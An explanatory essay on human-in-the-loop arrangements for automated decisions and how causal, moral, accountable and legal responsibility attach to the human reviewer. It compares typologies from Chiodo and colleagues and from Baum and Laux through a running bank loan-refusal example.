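# Human-in-the-loop set-ups and how responsibility attaches to automated decisions

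## What human-in-the-loop means and why accountability is given as the reason for it

In a human-in-the-loop set-up, a person takes part in an automated system's decisions, or can alter them, while the system is in use. Some laws require such set-ups, and companies and armed forces promise them for uses such as credit scoring, medical diagnosis and weapons. The usual reasons are that the person will catch the machine's mistakes and that somebody will be accountable for the mistakes that get through. But the person's job varies widely between set-ups, and whether either reason holds depends on what that job is.

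A bank that uses software to score loan applications can involve a loan officer to different degrees. The software might grant or refuse each loan and send the letter itself, while the officer sees only a monthly total. The officer might instead see the refusals on a screen and have an hour to stop any of them. Or the bank might hold every letter until she clicks "confirm", which she does three hundred times a day, seeing only a name and a score. She might also read the whole file, ring the applicant about a gap in employment and then decide for herself, treating the score as one piece of evidence. In every version except the first, the bank could tell its customers that a human is in the loop. But if a clerk has mistyped an applicant's date of birth, only the officer who reads the file has a decent chance of noticing.

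### Where the labels come from

The "loop" in "human-in-the-loop" comes from control engineering, where an automatic controller measures something, acts on it and measures again in a cycle called a control loop. Supervisory control is the study of people who oversee such controllers. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of these people as "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that closes the loop by itself. An early study, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), reviewed how operators could control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms to search for and recover objects underwater. Sheridan and Verplank had to decide how to divide a task between a person and a computer.

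The debate on autonomous weapons gave the labels most of their moral weight. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, classified robotic weapons by the human's role in an attack. A weapon with a human *in* the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, it does both without human input. A 2012 US directive made similar distinctions in different terms. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its on-the-loop category to the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and noted that the directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

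Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if an operator supervised it in name but had too little involvement to matter. Systems already in service gave reason for this caution, because their operators have very little time to decide. The C-RAM, a gun that the United States first deployed in Iraq in 2005, shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Peter W. Singer, a specialist in robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, observed that its operator has only a veto, must use it within half a second, and will seldom challenge what looks like the machine's better judgement. Israel's Iron Dome, by contrast, recommends a response and waits for its operator's command to fire. This operator too must decide almost at once, but still counts as in the loop under Human Rights Watch's definitions, which depend on who must act for the weapon to fire and not on how long they have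 to think.

A further label, *human in command*, applies to people who oversee a system as a whole rather than its individual decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses it for humans who determine a system's high-level functioning. The European Commission's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI list it beside in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches as a way to secure oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a close equivalent, the human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. At the bank this would be the credit director who sets the cut-off score and studies the default figures each quarter. She may never see an application, but she has more power over refusals than any loan officer.

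Computer scientists have broadened the vocabulary further. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "human-in-the-loop" can mean an annotator who labels training data, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Someone who labels old loans as good or bad to train a bank's software influences every later score. But that person takes no part in the decisions once the system is running, so they fall outside the definition at the start of this section.

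### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report also introduced a ten-level scale that engineers still use to rank how much a computer does. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then narrows it to a few, then suggests one. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. It always does so at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if the program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

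The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for responsibility. At level 5, in the wording that Baum and Laux quote, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto" and goes ahead by itself if no veto comes. Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the human's causal role in kind, although on the scale it is one more increment of machine authority. For example, if the officer at the bank is off sick for a day, no letters go out at level 5, but at level 6 they go out on schedule and no applicant can tell the difference.

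The scale does not rank how much the person contributes. An officer with a veto, a complete file and plenty of time may change more outcomes than one who must approve three hundred bare scores in a morning, although the scale gives the second officer's machine less authority. The scale leaves out time, information and the content of the exchange between person and machine. Chiodo and colleagues start with that exchange, sorting set-ups by whether the human has to give the machine no substantive input, one substantive answer at the end, or several along the way.

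### Causing, being to blame, answering and paying

"Responsible" is as ambiguous as "loop". Suppose the clerk mistakenly records a woman of thirty-four as a girl of sixteen. The software refuses the loan, the officer confirms the refusal, and the applicant loses the flat she was about to buy. (The error is adapted from Rahwan, who suggests that a human might spot it from the applicant's photograph.) The case raises four different questions about the officer, and answering one does not settle the others.

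One question is whether she *caused* the refusal. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, propose an inclusive test: a cause is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The clerk's slip, the software's age rule and the officer's click all count as causes under this test, but on their account a causal link does not entail blame or liability. They report that NHS England, in a document on patient safety, advises investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it so strongly with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues think this goes too far, because investigators cannot explain how the harm came about without discussing causes.

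*Moral responsibility* concerns whether blame or praise would be fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) links it to voluntary actions with morally significant outcomes. It reports that most accounts require some control over the outcome, some knowledge of the likely consequences and some freedom to act otherwise.

The political scientist Mark Bovens describes *accountability* as a social relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The officer's forum might be her manager or an internal auditor, and the bank's might be a regulator.

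*Liability*, finally, means that the law requires someone to pay for the outcome or exposes them to punishment. Not all writers use these distinctions. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, count the duties that come with a role as one of four senses of responsibility, and use "accountability" to mean being open to moral sanction.

The loan case shows how these differ. The officer might have submitted the application the day before the bank installed a corrected model that would have queried the date of birth. Her promptness would then have helped to cause the refusal, but nobody would blame her for it, question her about it or sue her.

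Suppose instead that she looks at the photograph, sees a woman plainly in her thirties, suspects a typing error and confirms the refusal anyway because she wants to go home. She is to blame. But if the bank keeps no record of who confirmed what, and the law gives the applicant no claim against an individual employee, she will never have to explain herself or pay anything. A person can therefore be morally responsible without being accountable or liable. She is still causally connected to the refusal, however, and on Porter and colleagues' view nobody is morally responsible for an outcome to which they have no causal connection.

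A person can be accountable for a decision she did not cause. A head of lending who joined a bank a month after it refused a loan may have to explain the refusal to the regulator, and may suffer for a poor explanation, even though she does not deserve blame for the refusal and owes the applicant nothing. Under vicarious liability, the law can make an employer pay for an employee's wrong even where the employer did nothing wrong itself. A bank that settles such a claim early may pay in full without ever explaining the decision to anyone.

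Porter and colleagues take the standard view that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents, so in this scheme the scoring model can only be a cause of the refusal. This leads to the worry about a *responsibility gap*, a harm that somebody seemingly should answer for, although nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Putting a person in the loop looks like an easy way to fill that gap.

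### Two reasons for requiring a person

Rahwan gives both reasons for keeping a human in the loop. A human can identify and correct misbehaviour by the system, as when someone notices the wrong age. A human can also serve as an "accountable entity", somebody who will bear the consequences of a mistake and therefore has an incentive to prevent it. Official and commercial promises tend to combine the two reasons, and Chiodo and colleagues note that people frequently invoke the human in the loop as a safeguard for "AI safety and accountability". Legal scholars have begun to separate them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists error correction and accountability as distinct roles, alongside several others.

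As machines make fewer errors, the safety reason for keeping a human in the loop weakens, but the accountability reason can remain. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. But an interviewee in defence surveillance worked under a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so the person must stay no matter how capable the technology becomes. Similarly, if the bank's software made fewer mistakes than any loan officer, the case for keeping the officer as a checker would be weak, but a customer might still want somebody to answer for the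 refusal.

Human Rights Watch judged that holding the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that nobody could punish the robot. It argued that the lack of an answerable person would mean a failure to deter future violations and to give victims meaningful retributive justice. But deterrence depends on control, and punishing the officer for a wrong birth date that her screen does not show will not help her catch the next one. Retribution is no easier to justify, since it presupposes that the person deserves punishment.

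Rahwan thought it hard to see any alternative to an accountable human until somebody finds a way to punish algorithms. That seems too strong for the bank, at least, because a bank is a legal person that can owe duties, explain itself to a regulator and pay compensation, whether or not an officer handled the file. Rahwan's examples of an accountable person also include programmers working over a development cycle of several years, far removed from any single decision. So the demand for accountability does not by itself show that a person must review the score before the bank sends the letter.

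A set-up can also serve one purpose and defeat the other. Suppose the bank splits each application among five anonymous checkers, who each verify one thing, such as identity or income. Fewer errors may get through, but when one does, the applicant may find no individual who can explain the whole decision. The officer with three hundred confirmations a day has the opposite problem, because her name is on every refusal but she prevents almost no errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving each decision turns into rubber-stamping, or approval without judgement, when the volume is high. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same effect among users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and keep asking for permission. Users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention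 to them. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes the problem worse.

The officer who only clicks "confirm" does little even for accountability. A forum can summon her, but accountability in Bovens's sense requires her to explain and justify the decision, and she can only say that the score was low. The people who chose the age rule, the cut-off and the daily quota could say more. If the regulator or a court looks no further than her, she takes the blame for a process she hardly influenced, and the people who designed it may never have to explain it. What must a person in her position do, know and control before she can properly be blamed, required to answer or held legally liable? And when should the bank have to pay for a decision in which no person took part?

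## Three set-ups defined by what the machine asks the human

What the loan officer can fairly be held responsible for depends partly on what she was able to change. In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, Chiodo and colleagues describe this exactly using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. They treat a human-in-the-loop set-up as a program with gaps that a person fills, and classify set-ups by the number of gaps and what difference the person's answers can make.

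### The person as an oracle

An *oracle machine* is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules but can consult an outside source, the oracle, about things it cannot work out for itself. It calculates on one tape and writes its questions on another. At certain points in the program, the oracle instantly replaces the question, *w*, with an answer, *f*(*w*), and the machine carries on. The function *f* is a rule that pairs every possible question with an answer.

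The machine's rules don't specify the oracle's answers, so they determine only a tree of possible computations. The tree starts from an input, such as a loan application, and can fork wherever the machine consults the oracle, with one branch for each possible answer. Once somebody supplies a particular *f*, only one path remains.

In Chiodo and colleagues' model, the developer builds the machine and the reviewer supplies *f*. They do not assume that the reviewer is truthful, consistent or well informed. She may learn on the job, change her mind, or choose her moral outlook at random each day, and several people may share the role. They cite a study of radiologists whose readings of prostate scans became more pessimistic as the day went on. A function can represent all of this if the question includes the time of day. The only requirement is that the developer cannot predict the answers, since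 otherwise the developer would write them into the program and do without the reviewer.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also represents human judgement as an oracle, but draws each answer at random, so the same question can receive different answers if asked twice.

If the person intervenes without being asked, the input counts as an answer to a query, because what prompted it makes no difference to the computation. The person can also answer any query with an emergency-stop symbol, written "!", which halts the machine immediately with no output.

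### When a question counts as real

Software can ask a person for input and then ignore it. Chiodo and colleagues therefore count only *real queries*, which must meet two conditions. Different answers must send the computation down different paths, and those paths must not all end in the same output, a situation they call "all roads lead to Rome". The possibility of an emergency stop does not count as an additional output.

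Suppose the bank's software prompts the officer to say how secure an applicant's job looks and recalculates the score from her answer, but under a separate rule it refuses anyone under eighteen. The question is a real query for most applicants, but not for the woman whom the clerk recorded as sixteen, because she will be refused whatever the officer answers. The officer sees the same question in both cases.

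An example in the paper's appendix shows that whether a query is real depends on the rest of the computation. A machine must guess a whole number *n*, given only that *n* is the sum of two other whole numbers, *m* and *k*. It first asks whether *m* is even. Whatever the answer, *n* could still be any number, so the query is not real. It then asks whether *k* is even. The two answers together show whether *n* is odd or even, so this query is real. If the machine had not asked about *m*, the answer about *k* would not have ruled anything out either.

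This matters when using the count to assign responsibility. If one person answered about *m* and another about *k*, only the second would have faced a real query, although the result depended equally on both.

The example also relies on a stricter test than the definition in the 2025 preprint, which requires only a fork and more than one possible output afterwards. The question about *m* would meet that definition. To exclude it, different answers have to leave different *sets* of possible outputs. This stricter test has an odd effect on decisions with only two outcomes. Suppose the software asks the officer ten yes/no questions and grants the loan if she says yes at least six times. Her first four answers cannot rule out either a grant or a refusal, so none of those four questions is real, although together they may decide the outcome. The looser test would count them, but it would also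 count a question whose answer the software stores and never uses, as long as some later question can affect the output.

### From a stop button to a conversation

If the machine never consults anyone and nobody can intervene, the human is out of the loop. The other set-ups differ in what the machine actually asks the human.

In *trivial monitoring*, the machine may consult the human, but never with a real query. The input alone determines the output, and the human decides only whether the machine produces it. Mathematically, the machine computes a *total function*, one that gives an output for every input, without help from *f*.

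In *endpoint action*, the machine asks exactly one real query and then halts, and the human's answer is the output. If *x* is the input, *h* is the machine's processing and *f* is the human's judgment, the output is *f*(*h*(*x*)). Computer scientists call this a *many-one reduction*. A reduction solves one problem with the help of something that solves another, and "many-one" means that many inputs can lead to the same question. If a bank's screen shows only a score, every applicant who scores 540 presents the officer with the same question, and she cannot tell them apart.

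In *involved interaction*, the machine makes more than one real query, and nobody has to set a maximum in advance. It works on the input and asks a question, then works on the answer and asks another question, which may depend on that answer. Eventually it computes an output from everything it has received. This is a *Turing reduction*. Chiodo and colleagues compare it to ping-pong and give the example of somebody writing with a chatbot, who repeatedly reads a draft and asks for a correction.

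They illustrate the three set-ups with a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, the planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it. Under endpoint action, the planner offers several routes with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, does some work, then asks when she needs to arrive, what she has to bring and whether anybody is coming with her. It may suggest a driving route, but it may also suggest taking the train, choosing a date nearer the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

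At the bank, an officer who has an hour to stop a refusal letter and one who must click "confirm" before it goes out are both doing trivial monitoring if their only alternative is to stop the letter. The classification does not distinguish a veto from a required approval, although Baum and Laux regard them as different in kind.

If the screen instead offers "grant" and "refuse", the set-up is an endpoint action. This holds even if the officer reads the whole file and rings the applicant before deciding for herself, because she still answers a single question on the screen and her answer is the decision. Her reading and the call are part of how she arrives at *f*(*w*), and the classification does not depend on how she arrives at it.

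Chiodo and colleagues suggest questions for involved interaction in lending, such as whether the applicant's postcode is relevant to the score, or what information should substitute for a missing credit history. For the woman with the wrong date of birth, the software might ask how a sixteen-year-old has twelve years of tax records. If the officer answers that the date is a typing error, the software can drop the age rule, recalculate and move on to the gap in her employment.

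### Why a fixed list amounts to one question

A route planner could also ask every driver the same short list of questions, such as whether they prefer speed or efficiency and how far apart their fuel stops can be. No question depends on an earlier answer, so the planner could print them all on one form. The completed form is then a single answer to one large question, even though the exchange looks like a conversation. Chiodo and colleagues identify this as a *bounded truth-table reduction* and place it between endpoint action and involved interaction.

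A set-up in which the machine can still process the human's answer is slightly more powerful than endpoint action, in which the answer is final. For example, the halting problem asks whether a given program will ever stop, and its complement asks whether the program will run for ever. A machine with an oracle for either problem can solve the other by asking one question and reversing the answer. A many-one reduction, which corresponds to endpoint action, can't do this because it must pass on the oracle's answer unaltered, and here no rewording of the question can replace the reversal. With a human oracle the restriction may not matter, since a bank can as easily ask "should we refuse?" as "should we grant?". Chiodo and colleagues leave open when it does.

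The visit to the sibling is different because each answer determines the next question. If the number of questions is limited, however, a machine could turn the conversation into an endpoint action by working out the result of every possible sequence of answers and asking the person to choose from the complete list. Twenty yes/no questions, for example, have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of answers.

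For a person, though, reading the list at one option a second would take twelve days, while answering twenty questions might take a few minutes, because each answer can discard half of the remaining options. Chiodo and colleagues use this contrast to argue that involved interaction can break a vast choice into manageable ones. Classical computability theory does not capture this advantage because it ignores the time and effort a computation takes. They suggest that one could read their catalogue of the ways reviewers fail as a comment on the limited resources of human oracles.

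### The case for involved interaction

Computability theorists call a many-one reduction *stronger* than a Turing reduction. They start from a problem and ask which oracles would suffice to solve it. Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, but not vice versa, so they learn more about how closely two problems are related from a many-one reduction.

Chiodo and colleagues reverse the ranking because they start from the oracle, the human, and consider which problems an organisation can solve with the staff it has. If the machine may ask only one question and must output the answer, the person has to be competent to settle the whole matter. A Turing reduction allows several questions, so it can use someone who knows only parts of the matter. A new employee may be unable to judge whether an applicant is creditworthy, but able to say that a date of birth looks wrong and that a gap in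 employment was parental leave. Turing reductions therefore cover more problems when the person is fixed.

The mathematics covers only what a well-designed exchange *could* achieve. The paper also describes practical benefits. More real queries give the person more influence over the result, more occasions to bring in values as well as facts, and more chances to notice a mistake before the machine acts on it. For example, an officer who sees the software asking about an applicant's religion can object before there is any score.

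The remaining benefit is transparency, because to ask a person something, a machine has to express part of its work in terms the person can understand. Chiodo and colleagues picture trivial monitoring as one large black box, and involved interaction as a chain of small ones with readable questions and answers in between. With more questions, a smaller share of the process is opaque.

This is plausible if the questions divide up a fixed amount of work. It is less plausible if the software reruns an entire neural network after every answer, as a chatbot does. The exchange then contains more readable text, but each step between two questions is as opaque as before. A question also shows what information the machine requests, but not necessarily how it will use the answer. The authors also accept that a long exchange makes it harder to trace a bad outcome to any one contribution.

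### Why a set-up's type is hard to prove

A company can easily show that a person is present, but it is harder to show how much the machine will require of that person. Chiodo and colleagues see technical, legal and moral obstacles to doing so.

Each label is technically difficult to establish because it applies to the whole tree. To show that a set-up is an endpoint action, the company must show that the machine *always* reaches a real query and could not have produced the output alone. For involved interaction, it must show that the machine always makes more than one such query. A few impressive transcripts cannot establish this, because the next application may take a path on which nobody has any influence. The woman with the wrong date of birth is on such a path if the age rule overrides everything the officer says.

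A human's answer can affect a decision without requiring any judgement, which creates a legal difficulty. Suppose a program asks the officer "What is 1+1?" and makes the loan depend on her reply. The definition counts this query because her answer can change the output, even though the machine could have done the sum itself. To exclude such cases, a regulator would also need to know whether the question calls for judgement, which they cannot tell from the shape of the tree.

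The moral difficulty is that a developer could deceive people by asking a serious question, to which the machine has no answer of its own, and then ignoring the reply or even doing the opposite. Chiodo and colleagues call the deliberate reversal of a person's input completely immoral. Under their definition, a question is not a real query if the software ignores the answer, but it is if the software reverses the answer, because the person still determines the output. Counting real queries would therefore expose a developer who ignores the officer's decisions but not one who reverses them. The officer could not detect either trick from her own screen.

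The authors nevertheless defend the formal approach as the best way they found to define the set-ups so that a company could not implement them "in name only". It lets an auditor look for two answers to the same question that lead to different results. Finding such a pair shows that the question matters in at least one case.

### When stopping is itself a decision

A driver who ignores a suggested route is where she was before and can look for another. It seems reasonable to say that the planner's computation ended without an output. But suppose the bank's software proposes to *grant* a loan and the officer stops it. To the applicant, who does not get the money, this is a refusal, and in law refusing a loan is a decision. The officer has settled the case, yet under the formal account there is no real query and the officer is a trivial monitor.

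The classification depends on which outcomes count as outputs. If refusal counts as one, the same button presents a real query and the set-up becomes an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues are inconsistent about this. In credit scoring, they treat rejecting an application as an output. In the sibling example, advice not to travel is also an output, but a driver who ignores a proposed route and stays at home has produced none. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their own labels depend on where the decision process is taken to begin and end, and the same is true of the labels here.

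For questions of responsibility, it is better to look at what happens to the affected person when the machine halts. If a halted refusal goes to a colleague for a fresh decision, there is no outcome yet. But if a halted grant leaves the applicant without a loan and nobody looks at it again, halting should count as an outcome. The point is even clearer for weapons, where the operator may only be able to stop a system that is about to fire, and whether it fires is the only outcome at issue. Chiodo and colleagues partly concede this, accepting in a note that cites their legal source, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, that a person who can only stop the machine may have a crucial safety role.

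Their category still captures a real limit on the person's power. An officer who can veto loans but not grant them can't help the woman recorded as sixteen, because the software never proposes to grant her one. Whether it is fair to blame the officer for a decision therefore depends on whether the loan was granted or refused.

### The program and the person using it

If a loan officer is free to grant or refuse any loan but refuses everyone with a score below 600 without opening the file, she is rubber-stamping, and a one-line program could replace her. Chiodo and colleagues say that such a set-up has "slipped back" from endpoint action to trivial monitoring, and they interpret the European Court of Justice's judgment on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA in this way.

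By their own definitions, however, the set-up has not changed type, because the types describe the machine, and its computation still branches at its query to the officer. Only *f* has become simple. The difference matters for blame because an officer who cannot grant the loan and one who can but never does will produce identical records, but only the second could have helped the applicant by paying attention.

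The paper has two replies. First, it insists that designers consider the types together with a separate list of the ways set-ups fail, which includes automation bias, and it does not offer the types as a complete test. Second, it argues that involved interaction makes rubber-stamping harder, because the person may face a question that has no yes/no answer, such as what should replace a missing credit history. An officer can still give the same stock reply every time, however, and the paper concedes that an algorithm might be able to answer all of the queries in such a set-up.

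Users can also change what the program asks of them. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for approval before each action or proceed without it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports, from Anthropic's own analysis of millions of interactions, that experienced users move towards automatic approval but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. It also reports that the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. A user who can only approve or halt each step is close to trivial monitoring, while one who answers several requests for clarification may be in an involved interaction. An investigator might be able to determine which of these took place from the settings and the session record, but not from the product's name.

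The model also does not distinguish between exchanges led by the human and those led by the machine. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, in *Human-in-the-Loop or AI-in-the-Loop?* (2025), argue that many systems described as having a "human in the loop" are actually AI-in-the-loop systems, in which the human is in control and the AI provides support. A doctor who consults a program five times and a program that consults a doctor five times could have the same computation tree. Chiodo and colleagues say in a note that what prompted the human's input still matters when evaluating safety. It also matters for responsibility, because a person who leads can raise whatever seems relevant, while a person who only answers depends on the machine to bring it up.

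Nothing in the mathematics requires the oracle to be a person either. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the oracle can equally represent search results or sensor readings. If the bank replaced its officer with an unpredictable outside database, the set-up's formal type would stay the same, but there would be no officer to blame or question. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that a person's contribution is sometimes moral rather than computational, as when the law requires a human to answer a question that a machine could handle, but that requirement comes from outside the model.

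### Arrangements between the types

Many working systems ask a person one question and then continue computing, or ask a limited number of questions. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave these out. Computability theory has many kinds of reduction between many-one and Turing reductions, and they chose to analyse those two first. They say it may be valuable to repeat the analysis for intermediate cases, including the one in which the machine asks the human once and then finishes the job.

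That omission is serious, because a single round can be the better design. One popular alternative is *learning to defer*, in which software decides most cases and passes the rest to a person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the ideal rule, which is to defer when the person is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer. A person can beat even a perfect statistical predictor by having information that the predictor lacks. The loan officer, for example, can get such information by telephone.

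*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a worked example of the accuracy such a system loses. The machine has one piece of information and the expert has another. Whoever receives the case decides it with only one of the two pieces, so on any given case the system's expected accuracy is an average of the expert's and the machine's, and cannot exceed the better of the two. If the machine instead asks the expert for the missing piece and combines it with its own, it is more accurate than either would be alone. The definition of endpoint action excludes this, because the machine makes a real query and then does more computation.

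Learning to defer is hard to classify for another reason. An application that goes to the officer gets an endpoint action, and one that does not has no human in the loop. The system as a whole fits neither description, because the machine does not always ask a real query. A single label would also hide whether anybody looked at an applicant's case, which is what she most needs to know. The woman recorded as sixteen would probably find that nobody had looked at hers, because the age rule would lead the software to assign near-certainty to its answer, making it unlikely to defer.

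### More questions and better judgement

The argument for involved interaction depends on the person using the opportunities that the questions create. Chiodo and colleagues do not claim that people always will, and they warn that long exchanges can tire the reviewer, that biases can build up from one answer to the next, and that many small interactions may hide superficial engagement and barely affect the output. Mitchell and colleagues describe how approval requests wear down users of AI agents. Most of those requests are not real queries, but real queries are no less tiring, and an officer who handles three hundred applications a day and must answer eight questions on each will face 2,400 questions daily.

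The choice of questions matters at least as much as their number. Software that assumes the recorded date of birth is correct might ask the officer about the applicant's postcode, employer and savings. Every answer might change the size of the loan it would have offered an adult, but it would still refuse her as too young. An officer with the complete file and one question to answer is more likely to notice that the date is wrong.

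## Classifications by causal role and by purpose

Counting real queries shows only what the loan officer's answers can change. Baum and Laux instead classify a human's role by what happens if the human gives no answer. The loan officer is a *gate* if the decision would not have gone out without her, and a *switch* if it would have, but she could have prevented, changed or overridden it. They call a gate's role *constitutive* and a switch's role *corrective*, and want to reserve "in the loop" for gates and "on the loop" for switches.

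Both definitions are counterfactual, meaning they depend on what would have happened otherwise. The officer is a gate if the same application would produce no decision without her contribution. She is a switch if it would produce a decision without her, but she could have changed that decision. A clerk who receives a copy of each letter and can do nothing about it is neither. The tests apply to the arrangement, not to how well anyone performs in it, so an officer who confirms every letter without reading it is still a gate.

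### When a switch acts

Baum and Laux distinguish switches by timing. A *synchronous* switch monitors the system as it runs and can intervene at once, like the officer who has an hour to stop a letter. An *asynchronous* switch reviews decisions periodically, like an auditor who goes through last month's refusals and reopens the wrong ones. An *anticipatory* switch limits what the system may do before it runs or between runs. For example, a manager might block the software from refusing anyone as too young until somebody has checked the date of birth.

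Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, including Baum, applied this scheme to a real case in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant chatted with 159 students, and the tutors read anonymised logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Faas and colleagues classify this as asynchronous oversight. But the team used the feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it affected students. The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered, even after the researchers improved the interface. The researchers concluded that the cause was the lack of a reliable connection between the tutors' interventions and the assistant's behaviour, rather than the interface.

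The case shows how easily a supposed asynchronous switch can fail to meet the definition. Tutors read each answer only after the student had seen it, and for most of the course their comments could not change the next answer either. Similarly, an auditor at the bank is a switch only if somebody acts on her findings.

### Judging independently or through the system

The taxonomy separately classifies arrangements by how the person reaches a judgement. In a *complementary* arrangement, the system only adds information, and the person could in principle have reached the same judgement independently. In a *hybrid* arrangement, the person partly perceives or reasons through the system, so the judgement could not have had the same content without it.

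This distinction applies to both gates and switches. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the evidence and the law is a gate with complementary judgement. A surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour through an augmented-reality display is a gate with hybrid judgement. Among switches, a supervisor who watches warehouse robots on camera judges independently of their planning software. A clinician who has worked for years with an early-warning system in intensive care may not, because she has learned to recognise danger by the patterns the system flags. Baum and Laux point out that she still relies on this learned perception when she overrides an alert. She may therefore miss the same patients as the system does.

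The distinction is a matter of degree, and the words "in principle" make it a weak test of independence. A loan officer who sees only a score could in principle have read the file and reached her own view, so her arrangement counts as complementary even though she has not formed one. Whether she can catch the software's mistakes also depends on what she looks at.

### Whether a gate can oversee

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor a system and who is able to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They infer that an overseer, in that role, is always a switch, meaning someone who stands outside the normal chain of decision and can step in without handling every case. According to Faas and colleagues, a gate that people pass routinely provides no oversight.

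The inference is open to challenge. An officer who reads each file and withholds approval from the bad decisions seems to be monitoring and intervening, even though no letter goes out without her. Baum and Laux reply that one person can hold both roles. Their example is the driver of a self-driving car, who is a gate for the destination, because the car cannot choose one, and a switch for the driving, because the car drives unless the driver takes over. But the driver's two roles apply to different decisions. The officer has one decision and one button, and it is hard to say what she would do as an overseer that she does not already do as a careful gate. To that extent, the claim that oversight is a switch role depends on how one chooses to define "oversight".

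Baum and Laux also warn that the two roles conflict in practice. The bank needs the officer's clicks to send its letters, and every letter she stops to examine puts her further behind on her three hundred. She is also judging a process she helps to run. They expect conflicts of interest and automation bias as a result. But separating the roles has a drawback too. Taking part keeps a person engaged and familiar with the cases, while a pure switch must stay alert to a process she is not otherwise involved in. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation often makes the remaining human work harder while giving people less practice at it.

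Users of AI agents are in the same position as the officer. Mitchell and colleagues describe a person who must authorise consequential actions and prevent unintended harm. They trace the first duty to debates on autonomous weapons and the second to aviation. A third tradition, from machine learning, uses the person's responses for further training, so a single click on "approve" may serve all three purposes.

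Where nobody else can do the overseeing, Baum and Laux suggest adding layers of review. Someone who approves no loans could study the pattern of refusals, and another person could check that the bank follows its legal duties. The software could also alert the officer when her decisions depart from an independent benchmark. Baum and Laux accept that neither the extra reviews nor the alerts remove the conflict.

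### Five versions of the loan case

The table below applies both classifications to the bank. The third column uses the types that Chiodo and colleagues define by real queries, and the fourth uses Baum and Laux's causal roles. Its entries hold if a stopped letter counts as no output and the software waits for the officer's answers.

| Version of the loan case | If the officer does nothing | Type by real queries | Causal role |
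|---|---|---|---|
| The letter goes out unless she stops it within an hour | The decision issues | Trivial monitoring | Switch, during the decision |
| The letter waits until she approves or stops it | No decision issues | Trivial monitoring | Gate |
| The software offers several loan terms, or a refusal, and she chooses | No decision issues | Endpoint action | Gate |
| The software asks her a series of questions, each depending on her earlier answers, and then decides | No decision issues | Involved interaction | Gate |
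| She audits last month's decisions and can reopen them | The decision has already issued | Human out of the loop | Switch, after the decision |

The sharpest disagreement is over mandatory approval. Chiodo and colleagues equate trivial monitoring with a human *on* the loop who can only stop the process. Baum and Laux place the same officer fully *in* the loop, because nothing happens without her. Two consultants could therefore describe the same screen at the bank in contradictory terms, each citing a published definition. The classifications also differ on the monthly audit. Nobody can influence the original computation, so it involves no human if we count real queries, but the auditor can still correct the decision.

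Whether the bank uses a veto window or mandatory approval affects how to interpret the officer's silence. With a veto window, the letter refusing the woman recorded as sixteen could go out while the officer was at lunch. To blame the officer, somebody would have to show that she saw the letter or should have seen it. With mandatory approval, a particular person clicked to approve the refusal, and the bank can usually find out who, so a regulator has somebody to question.

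As with the officer's sick day, having fewer reviewers delays the letters under mandatory approval but not under a veto window. An organisation therefore suffers some of the consequences of neglecting a gate, but almost none of the consequences of neglecting a switch.

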